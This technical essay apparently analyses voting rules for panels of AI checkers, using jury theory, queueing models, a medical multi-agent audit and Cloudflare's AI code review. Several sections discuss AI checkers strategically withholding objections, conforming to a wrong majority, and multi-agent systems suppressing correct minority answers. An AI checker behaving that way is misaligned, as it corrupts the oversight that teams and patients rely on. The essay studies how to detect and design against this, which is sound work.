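In a test on 5,094 references, the system accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. Dong and colleagues describe this as consistent with a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.0024%, or p³ with p at about 2.9%. But zero failures in 1,280 trials only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.23%, a limit roughly 100 times higher. Supporting the lower figure by testing alone would take about 125,000 fabricated references with no failures.

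The rest of the claim depends on the agents' errors being independent, and even a small share of errors with a common cause would undermine it. For example, a fabricated reference may be in a database that all three agents rely on, directly or through other sources. If 1% of each agent's misses had a common cause, the system would accept about 0.03% of fabricated references, 13 times the claimed limit. A test with 1,280 fabricated references would still show no failures about two times in three.

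The trade-off also remains. The system gave an unambiguous verdict on 93.4% of the references, which leaves about 340 for a person to resolve. Using different evidence is a sensible way to make shared errors rarer, and zero failures is a good result, but neither shows how fast errors would fall with more agents.

*MAT-Cell* (2026), which describes a system for identifying cell types, also assumes that verifiers err independently. Under that assumption, it proves that the chance of unanimously approving a false claim falls exponentially with the number of verifiers. It argues that giving verifiers different lines of reasoning supports the assumption, but verifiers that reason differently can still make the same mistake.

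### When every reviewer was wrong

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, April 2026) describes a 31-day campaign in which AI agents found and reviewed possible flaws in widely used software. The reviewers rejected about 79% of about 171 candidates. Two cases show unanimous reviewers making opposite mistakes.

The first concerned OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Ten reviewers, including one from a more capable tier of models, all confirmed a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and comparing the program's responses. A fresh agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key gave identical results, so an attacker would have no difference to detect.

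All the reviewers wrongly assumed that any correctly formatted message yields the real key. The original does, but an altered copy can have the right format and still produce a wrong key. That copy then fails a later check, just as a badly formatted one does. Because no reviewer objected, no choice of k or weights could have stopped the report.

The second case was a real flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colours. The reviewers unanimously rejected it because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB. Another agent, given the different task of finding a way to trigger the flaw, did so with only 4.8 KB. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number.

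Agarwal concludes from such cases that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. Kohli's results suggest this goes too far, since unanimous verdicts there were wrong much less often than split ones. Agarwal's cases are also memorable failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often unanimous reviewers are wrong. A single person ran the campaign and changed the method along the way, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

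### Which kinds of diversity help

Changing how one asks the same models makes little difference. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or increased the randomness of the answers, the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that letting checkers talk to each other generally removes their independence.

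Using models from different companies gives mixed results. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel's effective number of independent votes fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

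Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation much more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. A weak checker can make different mistakes from a strong one and still be wrong too often for its vote to count equally.

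Two studies of mixed panels are more encouraging. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three different small safety judges with committees of three judges from the same model. Majority votes in the mixed committees raised fewer false alarms for several of the AI systems under review, but not all. In Agarwal's campaign, a model from a second family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved.

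Mixed panels resemble N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that the versions don't all fail on the same input. Agarwal points out that experiments have cast doubt on whether such versions fail independently.

Checkers are less likely to make the same mistakes when they use different evidence. *HALLMARK* describes a cautious program that checks references in two ways. It flags a reference when several databases have no record of it, and it also looks for records that contradict the reference's details. A gap in the databases can cause the first check to fail without affecting the second.

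Running the software to test a claim is a stronger check than reviewing the argument for it, because the result doesn't depend on whether the argument sounds convincing. But tests can still mislead. In one of Agarwal's tests, the test program detected its own calculation instead of a leak in the software, so it appeared to confirm a flaw.

Adding a test that catches only some faults can reduce missed faults more than adding checkers. In the shared-verdict example under a veto, replacing the three checkers with ten that still share one verdict half the time lowers the share of faults missed from 16.4% to 15.0%, but raises the false-alarm rate from 18.6% to 37.6%. If the team instead keeps three checkers and adds a test that catches 40% of faults, independently of the checkers, and never fails a sound item, the share of faults missed falls to 9.8% and the false-alarm rate stays at 18.6%.

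## When checkers anticipate or influence each other's votes

The error rates used so far assume that each checker reports what it concluded from the item alone. A checker that knows the rule may realize that its objection would decide the outcome and withhold that objection, which is called strategic voting. A checker that sees the other verdicts may give way to the majority, which is called conformity. Either can make a one-objection veto miss more faults than the formulas predict, but they require different remedies.

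### Why a juror may vote against the evidence

Most people expect a unanimity requirement to protect innocent defendants. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that it can fail to do so when jurors take account of how the others vote. Their jury corresponds to a checking panel as follows:

| Jury | Checking panel |
|---|---|
| Guilty defendant | Sound item |
| Innocent defendant | Faulty item |
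| Vote to acquit | Objection |
| Conviction only if all jurors agree | One-objection veto |
| Convicting an innocent defendant | Missed error |
| Acquitting a guilty defendant | False alarm |

In the model, half of the defendants are guilty. Each of n jurors receives a private signal of guilt or innocence, which is right with probability p, independently of the others. All the jurors want to convict only if the probability of guilt is above the same threshold q. With q = 0.9, convicting an innocent defendant is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so L = 9.

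One of 12 jurors has a signal that points to innocence. Any other vote to acquit would free the defendant, so this juror's vote matters only if the other 11 all vote to convict, and the juror should choose as if they had. Suppose the others vote honestly and p, the chance that a signal is correct, is 0.8. Each signal then multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 4. Eleven guilty signals and one innocent signal make the odds 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the juror should vote to convict.

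But if every juror reasoned this way and always voted to convict, the votes would carry no information. A juror with an innocent signal would then have only that signal to go on. It leaves a 20% chance of guilt, so the juror should vote to acquit. In equilibrium, jurors with a guilty signal always vote to convict, and jurors with an innocent signal do so with a probability σ strictly between 0 and 1. A juror therefore votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability x = p + (1 − p)σ and an innocent one with probability y = (1 − p) + pσ.

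For jurors to mix their votes like this, a juror with an innocent signal must be indifferent between the two votes. That happens when the probability of guilt, given the innocent signal and n − 1 votes to convict, is exactly q:

(1 − p)xⁿ⁻¹ / [(1 − p)xⁿ⁻¹ + pyⁿ⁻¹] = q

Solving for σ gives

σ = [pX − (1 − p)] / [p − (1 − p)X], where X = [(1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp)]^(1/(n − 1))

For 12 jurors with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, X is 0.722 and σ is 0.576, so a juror with an innocent signal still votes to convict more than half the time. Each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.915 and an innocent one with probability 0.661. Raising these to the 12th power gives a 34.5% chance of conviction for a guilty defendant and a 0.7% chance for an innocent one.

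The table compares this with honest voting under unanimity and with a rule that convicts on seven votes. The last column adds up the harm for 100 guilty and 100 innocent defendants, counting a wrongful acquittal as 1 and a wrongful conviction as 9.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 4 in a billion | 93% | 93 |
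| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.7% | 65% | 72 |
| Seven of 12, honest votes | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5 |

Strategic voting removes nearly all of the protection that unanimity seemed to give the innocent. By the jurors' own standard, it is still better than honest voting, because an honest jury would acquit almost everyone under this rule. The unanimity rule is at fault. If conviction takes seven votes instead, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are both rarer than under unanimity with strategic jurors, and no juror has a reason to vote against their signal. In a 12-member checking panel that requires seven approvals, six objections block an item.

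A larger jury does not help. With these values of p and q, strategic juries of 6, 12 and 24 convict 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.8% of innocent defendants, and acquit 61%, 65% and 68% of guilty ones. As the jury grows, the two error rates approach

innocent convicted → [(1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp)]^(p/(2p − 1))

guilty acquitted → 1 − [(1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp)]^((1 − p)/(2p − 1))

or 0.84% and 70% in the example. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the first of these limits the Jury Paradox, since the chance of convicting an innocent defendant never falls to zero however many jurors must agree. Under rules that require a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity, both errors vanish as the jury grows.

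### When an honest vote is the rational one

The seven-vote rule removes the incentive to vote strategically because it is the best rule for honest voters. A juror's vote matters only when the other votes leave the count one short of the threshold. If the threshold is in the right place, the juror's own signal should then decide the outcome. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, credit David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks with proving that when members share the same aims and are equally competent, honest voting is rational if and only if the rule is the best one for honest votes.

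The break-even cost ratios therefore show when checkers in the running example would have a reason to vote strategically. Under a veto, an objection changes the outcome only if the other two checkers pass the item. An item with one objection and two passes is faulty 8% of the time, so blocking it is justified only if L is above 11.6. A checker that knows this should still report its objection at L = 20, but should sometimes withhold it at L = 5. Under the equilibrium formula, adapted to these error rates, each checker withholds about 24% of its objections at L = 5. This reduces the daily cost from 257 to 241, still far above the 133 that the team would get by requiring two objections to block an item.

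Checkers can also have the opposite incentive, to object without having found a fault. If the team requires two objections although L is 20, a checker's vote matters only when exactly one of the others objects. In that case, the item has an 8% chance of being faulty even if this checker found nothing wrong. At this L, an item is worth blocking if that chance is above 4.8%, so the checker should object.

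With unequal checkers, honest voting is still always rational under the best weighted rule. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that among rules that count every vote equally, honest voting can be rational only under the best one, and even then a weak checker may do better by ignoring its own judgement. This happens in the earlier panel with one strong checker, A, and two weaker ones, B and C. At L = 20 the veto was the best equal-vote rule, with a daily cost of 385, but the cost would drop to 245 if B and C never objected and left the decision to A.

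Some improvements require several members to change their votes together. In an example from their 2007 paper, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich combine an expert who is always right with two members who are each right two thirds of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right 8/9 of the time. If one weaker member always votes the same way, that falls to 5/6. But if one weaker member always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel and the expert decides, so the committee is always right.

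According to the main theorem of the 2007 paper, when members share the same aims, the same equal-vote rule is best whether they all vote honestly, all vote strategically or do a mixture of both. A team can therefore choose k from its checkers' error rates when voting honestly, without finding out whether they reason about each other. The theorem doesn't hold if members can also choose how certain they must be before they object, as AI checkers may be able to.

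### Mistrials and talking before the vote

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, one vote to acquit sets the defendant free, and the jurors never talk. Real juries deliberate, and a split jury may lead to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each of these features to the model separately. With either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids trial errors better than any other rule.

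If any split produces a mistrial, a juror's vote matters both when all the others vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit, because a dissenting vote causes a mistrial in either case. The first situation suggests guilt and the second innocence, so a juror can no longer assume that a decisive vote comes with overwhelming evidence of guilt. If jurors can communicate before voting and have the same aims, they have no reason to lie about their signals, so they can pool them and vote for whatever verdict the combined evidence supports.

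Coughlan's result depends on jurors sharing what they know. Feddersen was less confident that they would, and told Chen (2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

For a checking panel, the nearest equivalent of a mistrial is escalation. Suppose a lone objection sends an item to a reviewer who always decides correctly. In the running example at L = 5, releasing an item with one objection causes an average loss of 0.4 false-alarm units, so a checker should report its objection as long as the loss from a review is below 0.4 units. If the objection blocked the item outright, the checker would have a reason to withhold it.

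### The laboratory test

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of people a decision problem structured like a jury trial. They varied the group size (three or six), whether the equivalent of a conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members could deliberate before voting.

Under unanimity, a large fraction of the participants voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts for individuals. The groups' decisions did not fit the model, because unanimity led to fewer wrong convictions than majority rule.

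The two findings are compatible because the probability of a unanimous conviction is the product of each juror's probability of voting to convict, so a moderate error in predicting individual votes becomes a large error in predicting verdicts. For illustration, if six jurors have signals that are 70% accurate, and convicting the innocent is as bad as acquitting the guilty, the model predicts that jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict 65% of the time. Unanimity then convicts 19% of innocent defendants, compared with 7% under majority rule with honest votes. If only 45% of jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict, strategic voting is still common, but unanimity convicts just 5% of innocent defendants.

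For the groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group outcomes with a model called quantal response equilibrium. It assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. People do vote strategically, then, but the worst predicted consequence of strategic voting did not appear. A few jurors who vote honestly, or just unpredictably, can preserve much of a veto's protection.

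### Whether AI checkers vote strategically

A checker can reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror only if it knows the voting rule, the number of other checkers, their reliability and the harm done by each kind of error. Its instructions must also tell it to aim for a good decision by the panel rather than a correct verdict of its own. A checker that receives only a proof and a request to find errors has almost none of this. A developer might supply some of it without much thought, for example in a prompt that describes the whole pipeline or warns that any objection is final.

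Language models can handle at least part of the reasoning. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), copies of one model represent three constituencies that bargain over a plan under majority or unanimity rule, each trying to maximise its own constituency's payoff. Models first had to pass a screening test, in which a Qwen model correctly cast all 12 votes that decided the outcome. But it could read its payoffs from a table, whereas a checker would have to infer from the other votes whether an item was sound, which is the harder step in the jury model. The representatives also had competing interests, while checkers are supposed to share one aim.

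*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a way to test for such behaviour. It gives a model a set of preferences, a voting rule and information about the election, then calculates the result of every ballot the model could cast. This distinguishes a model that votes honestly when another ballot would serve it better from one that tries to manipulate the vote but misapplies the rule. The paper also varies how the prompt frames the model's role, such as a sincere voter or a strategic one. The same method would work for checkers, although their task is to report evidence rather than satisfy preferences.

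Language models have also served as simulated jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) measured how they respond to emotional statements by defendants and found that the models' early impressions tend to persist. The study leaves out jury discussion and the need for a unanimous verdict, so each simulated juror decides alone, with no other votes to anticipate.

None of these experiments puts a checker in the juror's position, with its own evidence about an item and a veto over its release. A team can test this on labelled items by giving checkers the usual prompt in one group of runs and telling them in another that a single objection will block the item. If objections are rarer in the second group, the cause may be strategic reasoning or greater caution about a final decision. Varying the stated number of checkers helps to distinguish the two, because a checker that is only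 more cautious has no reason to respond to the size of the panel. In the jury example, by contrast, jurors ignore 27% of innocent signals on a jury of six, 58% on a jury of 12 and 77% on a jury of 24.

The model's internal activity might also reveal a withheld objection. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared models' stated verdicts with judgements extracted from their internal activity. When the researchers negated the question or reversed the meaning of the answers, the stated verdicts became worse at separating the two classes of input. Their score fell by 0.127, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the score for the extracted judgements fell by 0.024. A change in the stated verdict therefore doesn't always mean that the underlying judgement has changed. The researchers changed the wording of the question and answers, not the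 consequences of an objection, so whether the method would detect strategic voting is an open question.

### Giving way to the majority

A checker can also drop a correct objection without reasoning strategically. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich mention that members of human committees may be reluctant to express an unpopular view, and that less experienced members may defer too much to more experienced or more eloquent ones.

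Human jurors seem to influence each other's votes a lot. *Evolutionary game model of group choice dilemmas on hypergraphs* (2021) quotes an older finding from jury research that a jury usually reaches the verdict its first majority favored. On that account, deliberation mainly turns the majority into a consensus through group pressure.

If checkers always adopted the panel's initial majority view, every final vote would be unanimous and the choice of k would not matter. In the running example, the veto, the majority rule and the rule that needs all three objections would each catch 78.4% of faults and block 2.8% of sound items, the same as majority voting without discussion. At L = 20, a team that thought it had a veto would lose 457 units a day instead of 298. If lone objectors gave in only half of the time and nobody else changed their vote, the veto would miss 12 faulty items a day instead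 of 2.7, and the daily loss would be 378 units.

Conformity, like strategic silence, can help when the rule is wrong. At L = 5, where one objection shouldn't block an item, the same mild conformity reduces the veto's daily loss from 257 to 195. Changing k instead would reduce it to 133, and the team would know which rule it was using.

### The medical audit

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied six systems in which language models play medical specialists, comment on each other's views and agree on an answer. They ran the systems on six sets of medical questions, some with images, using four model settings for each type of question. An automated auditor recorded failures at fixed points in 14,400 cases without changing the discussions. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and the figures here come from a later version.

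In 98.4% of cases, at least one discussion step repeated an initial view instead of going back to the evidence. In 5.1% of cases, an agent in the minority had the correct answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. In one of these, an agent acting as a radiologist saw enlarged ventricles on a scan, but two others read them as normal and the system adopted their reading. A rule that lets one critical finding block an answer would have let the radiologist's finding block this one.

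The 5.1% is a share of all cases, including the many in which no minority had the right answer, so it understates how often a correct minority loses. It also doesn't measure conformity directly, because majority voting without discussion would overrule some correct minorities too, and the audit doesn't compare each result with a vote taken before discussion.

Suppression of correct minorities was more common in later rounds, rising from about 4% of synthesis and decision steps in the first round to 17% to 19% in the second and third. Discussion may be causing the increase, but cases that reach a second round are probably harder and more disputed to begin with.

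Influence is clearer in another case, where an agent looking at a pathology image first chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted this false description, and eventually all of them agreed on a wrong answer. A veto at the end would not have helped because no agent objected by then, but collecting separate verdicts at the start would have recorded at least one correct answer.

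An agent's assigned role also had a strong effect. In 28.8% of cases, the system treated the role as sufficient reason to accept the agent's view. With one pelvic scan, two specialists kept the same answer in the second round, but the final answer followed the agent labelled as the radiologist. The role works like a large weight in a weighted vote, but nobody has measured whether the agent deserves it. In 42.7% of cases, agents failed to show the specialist reasoning that their role called for, so the role doesn't guarantee expertise.

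Agreement on an answer could also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three specialists once chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A vote count would have shown unanimous support.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues had three medical experts judge 400 of its decisions. Taking the experts' majority as correct, 48 of the 200 failures it reported were false, and it missed six failures in the 200 decisions where it reported none. If these average error rates also held for suppressed minorities, the true rate of suppression would be nearer 7% than 5%, because even a small share of misses adds up when most cases have no reported failure. The rates for single failures are therefore approximate, but errors of this size could not account for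 a failure found in nearly every case.

Discussion did sometimes help. In one case, a reviewing agent went back to the evidence and pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced breathing tubes, and the discussion changed course. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating a later agent's agreement as real support only if it has re-examined the source or added something new.

### Collecting the votes and disclosing the rule

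The simplest protection against conformity is to collect every checker's verdict, findings and severity grades before any checker sees another's report. The software should store these first reports and apply the rule to them. If the checkers talk first, the error rates the team measured for each checker alone no longer apply to their votes.

Checkers can still discuss the findings afterward. A fresh checker can compare each finding with the item without knowing how many others reported it or what roles they had. The team should drop an objection only when that checker can point to the passage or test that refutes it. The final vote doesn't show whether someone withdrew an objection because of a good counterargument or because of pressure. If the team lets objectors withdraw their own objections, it should therefore record the withdrawals and check on labelled items whether the withdrawn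 objections were mostly wrong.

Even a checker that never sees another vote can anticipate one, so whether to tell the checkers the rule is a separate choice. For most panels, it is safer to leave the rule out of the prompt, ask each checker to judge the item by a fixed standard, and choose k from the measured error rates. If some checkers guess the rule anyway, they have no reason to misreport as long as k is well chosen and the checkers are equally good and share the same aim.

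Sometimes a checker's standard has to account for later steps in verification. OSVERIFY's proposer, for example, reports even borderline gaps because a validator will check them. A team can usually write that standard directly into the prompt ("report every important step that lacks a justification"), so the checker doesn't have to derive it from the voting rule. If the team discloses the rule to the checker, any change to k or to the number of checkers also changes the prompt, so the team has to measure the error rates again.

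## Review load, delay and the errors nobody sees

The error rates of a rule also determine how much work it creates for human reviewers. Suppose the team in the running example escalates every blocked item instead of rejecting it, and its reviewers can read 350 items in an eight-hour day. Each false alarm now has to be reviewed, which delays the item, while missed errors still go out without human review.

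| Rule | Items sent to people a day | Share that is faulty | Missed errors a day | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-objection veto | 341 | 29% | 2.7 | 55 minutes |
| Mixed rule | 152 | 55% | 17.3 | 2.4 minutes |
| Two objections of three | 104 | 76% | 21.6 | 1.9 minutes |

The veto sends people about twice as many items as the mixed rule, but each item takes over 20 times as long to get a decision.

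### Why the queue grows so fast

The times in the table come from the simplest model of a queue. Items arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and reviewers work through them in a single line. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Unfinished items carry over to the next working day.

Let λ be the number of items that arrive in a day, μ the number that reviewers can handle, and N the average number waiting or under review. A new item waits for the N items ahead of it and then for its own review. Each of these takes 1/μ of a day on average, so the average total time is W = (N + 1)/μ. In the long run N also equals λW, because λ items arrive each day and each one stays for W days. Putting the two together gives

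W = 1/(μ − λ)

Delay therefore depends on spare capacity. The veto leaves room for about 9 more items a day, and the mixed rule for about 198. If the veto's false-alarm rate rose by one percentage point, 350 items would arrive each day and the backlog would grow indefinitely.

Treating the reviewers as one very fast person makes each review last only 1.4 minutes. Ten reviewers who each need about 14 minutes per item have the same capacity, but the average times become about 63 minutes under the veto and 14 under the mixed rule. The gap between the rules is then smaller as a ratio but almost the same in minutes. A queue near capacity also takes weeks to build up to its average, so a short trial would make the veto look faster than it is.

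The break-even calculations treated every false alarm as equally harmful. This is wrong near full capacity, because each extra item also delays the items behind it. Under the veto, one more item a day adds about five working days of waiting in total, spread over everything in the queue, compared with about four minutes under the mixed rule. A team short of reviewers should therefore count a false alarm as more harmful, which lowers L and favours requiring more objections.

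### When people review what passes

In the search for new mathematical results, the queue consists of the items that the checkers passed. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of human reviews per sound item kept. With b for the base rate of faults, C for the rule's catch rate and F for its false-alarm rate, it is

reviews per sound item kept = 1 + b(1 − C)/((1 − b)(1 − F))

The 1 is the review of the sound item, and the rest is the number of faulty items people have to read along with it.

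With the earlier catch rates for the Putnam problems (38.4% for voting and 70.4% for OSVERIFY) and a false-alarm rate of 5% for both, the formula gives:

| Share of candidates that are faulty | No checkers | Voting | OSVERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 65 | 32 |

Compared with voting, OSVERIFY cuts reviews of faulty solutions by about 52%, whatever the base rate. This saves a third of a review per sound item when half of the candidates are sound, and 33 reviews per sound item when one in a hundred is. Across their three sets of problems, Nie and colleagues report an average reduction of 46% with gpt-oss-120b, and 57% after they trained the validator.

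The formula doesn't count the sound items that the rule rejects. If 99% of items are faulty, a rule that rejects 99.9% of faulty items and 90% of sound ones needs only two reviews per sound item kept, but it loses nine out of ten discoveries.

Reviewing the items that pass makes little sense for the team in the running example, because under the veto people would read 659 items a day to find 2.7 faulty ones.

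### Checking in sequence

The team can also run fewer checks without changing any decision. Under a veto, one objection settles the outcome, so the remaining checkers need not read the item. A sound item passes each checker with probability 0.9, so it needs 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² = 2.71 checks on average, rather than three. A faulty item passes each with probability 0.3, so it needs 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² = 1.39.

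Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation that works this way a hierarchy, because each level evaluates only the projects the level below approved. If a level approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy of n levels needs (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) evaluations on average, compared with n for a committee. They also describe the opposite chain, a polyarchy, in which a project goes to another evaluator only after a rejection, and one approval accepts it. A polyarchy of three checkers corresponds to blocking an item only if all three object.

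Other rules allow early stopping too:

| Rule | Checking stops at | Checks per sound item | Checks per faulty item | Average at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-objection veto | the first objection | 2.71 | 1.39 | 2.58 |
| Two objections of three | two matching votes | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| All three must object | the first approval | 1.11 | 2.19 | 1.22 |
| Mixed rule | a critical finding or a second ordinary one | 2.93 | 2.25 | 2.87 |

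The veto saves only 14% of the checks here because most items are sound and most sound items need all three checks. If half of the items were faulty, it would save 32%. The mixed rule saves under 5% because the third checker might still report something critical even after two clean reports.

Sah and Stiglitz show that costlier evaluations favour both kinds of chain over a committee, but they add that delay can reverse this. A hierarchy takes longest over the projects it accepts. If each check takes four minutes, three checks delay a sound item by 12 minutes when run in sequence and by four when run at the same time.

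Stopping early also discards information. An author may fix one fault, resubmit and only then hear about the next. The team also can't see how often its checkers object to the same items, so it should still run the full panel on a random sample.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

Radiology reports seldom contain errors, so even a good checker raises mostly false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested three ways of proofreading 1,000 reports from a hospital database. They used only reports that no physician had marked as erroneous and added no errors.

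In the simplest version, OpenAI's o3 read the whole report and looked for errors with a single prompt. In the next version, a much cheaper model first removed everything except the findings and the conclusion. The last version also had o3 work in two steps, first listing possible errors and then re-examining each one.

| Version | Reports flagged | Real errors | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
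| Single prompt | 191 | 12 | 6.3% |
| Cleaned report, single prompt | 164 | 13 | 7.9% |
| Cleaned report, separate re-examination | 88 | 14 | 15.9% |

Most of the improvement came from re-examination, which has the same role as OSVERIFY's validator. In one typical false alarm, the model flagged a normal overall liver shape and lesions inside the liver as contradictory. Re-examination removed such cases but still left about five false alarms for every real error. In a sample of 30 of these false alarms, the model had flagged clinically acceptable wording in 16 and a contradiction without enough support in 13.

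Human time was by far the largest cost. Kim and colleagues estimate a radiologist's time at $4.74 a minute. If each flagged report takes one minute to read, the single prompt leads to about $900 in reading costs per 1,000 reports, compared with $9.72 for the model. The last version lowered these costs to about $420 for reading and $5.57 for the model.

Kim and colleagues warn of *alert fatigue*, in which people who get too many false warnings start to ignore the real ones. They note that hospital warnings about drug interactions or sepsis also usually have low precision, because missing a critical event is unacceptable. But their claim about how people respond to false warnings comes from earlier work. In their own study, doctors judged the flags carefully to establish the truth, so the study can't show how doctors would treat the same flags during a busy shift.

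Even mild fatigue could cancel the benefit of a strict rule. In the running example, the veto misses about one critical fault every two days, and the mixed rule misses about one a day. If reviewers approved 3% of the critical faults that the veto sent them, and none under the mixed rule, both rules would release the same number of critical faults. If they approved a fifth of all the real faults, the veto would release 22 faulty items a day, about as many as the two-objection rule with attentive reviewers. Nobody has measured whether reviewers become this much less careful when 29% of their items are faulty instead of 55%. A team can measure this on its own reviewers, as described below.

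### Code review in which critical findings block

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a deployed system close to the mixed rule. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, up to seven AI reviewers examine every proposed code change, each covering a different subject. They grade each finding as critical (it will cause an outage or an attacker can exploit it), a warning or a suggestion. A coordinating model merges duplicates and drops findings it classifies as false or trivial, checking the source code in uncertain cases.

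Any critical finding blocks the change. The system approves a change with a single warning and attaches a comment, but withdraws its approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk. The coordinator judges what counts as a pattern, so the threshold for warnings isn't a fixed number.

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and 99% finished within about ten and a half minutes. Before Cloudflare introduced the system, the median wait for a first review was often hours, but that was a wait for a human reviewer, and Cloudflare doesn't claim to have replaced human reviewers.

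Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer lists 7,425 critical findings, about 5% of the total. If each had blocked a different change, the system would have blocked 15% of all changes at some point. The true share is probably lower, because one change can have several critical findings and later reviews repeat any that are still unfixed. The code-quality reviewer produced 87% of the critical findings, so its errors affect the number of false alarms most.

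Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, which they did 288 times, for 0.6% of changes. That percentage is a poor estimate of the false alarm rate. Overrides for urgent fixes and model provider outages inflate it. Other factors push it down, since it leaves out findings that engineers dismissed by replying "won't fix", which the system treats as resolved, and it is a share of all changes, including the large majority that the system never blocked. A better measure would be the share of blocked changes that engineers pushed through or whose findings they dismissed.

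Cloudflare attributes its low average of about 1.2 findings per review largely to instructions on what not to report. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. Without such limits, according to Cloudflare, developers get a stream of speculative warnings and immediately learn to ignore them. This claim is based on the builders' experience rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the concern about alert fatigue in hospitals.

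Even a review that takes a few minutes can be too slow. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that engineers complained about the delay and about the extra round trip after each finding. Cloudflare responded by moving rules that a program can check mechanically into ordinary code-checking tools, which run in milliseconds, and by letting engineers run the AI review on their own machines before submitting. Fast mechanical checks also make sense as the first step in a sequence, because any item they stop doesn't need a slower check.

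Neither account gives the number of faulty changes that the system approved.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A team that reviews only blocked items learns how often its blocks are right but not how many faults it misses. Under the veto, reviewers find about 97 real faults and 244 false alarms a day. If the day's items contain 100 faulty ones, the team releases about 3 of them. But reviewers would see the same counts if there were 200 faulty items and the panel caught just under half, and the team would then release about 103.

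In the radiology study, each version found every error that the previous one had found, but doctors read only the flagged reports, so errors that all three versions missed were not counted.

When checkers catch fewer faults, the process can look better to a manager who watches only the queue. Suppose the faults become subtler and each checker catches 50% of them instead of 70%. The veto then misses 12.5 faulty items a day instead of 2.7, but it sends fewer items to people, so the average time until a decision falls from 55 minutes to 26.

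Auditors face the same problem. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that an auditor can't find items missing from an account by sampling the items recorded in it. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. Similarly, a checking panel has to sample the items it released to find errors it missed.

### How auditors sample

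AS 2315 distinguishes two kinds of sampling error. In an *incorrect acceptance*, the sample supports the accounts although they are materially misstated. In an *incorrect rejection*, the sample suggests a material misstatement although there is none. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency, because an auditor who wrongly suspects a problem does more work and ordinarily reaches the right conclusion. After an incorrect acceptance, the auditor has no suspicion that would prompt more work.

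Auditors also use sampling to test whether a company's controls work. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. If a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

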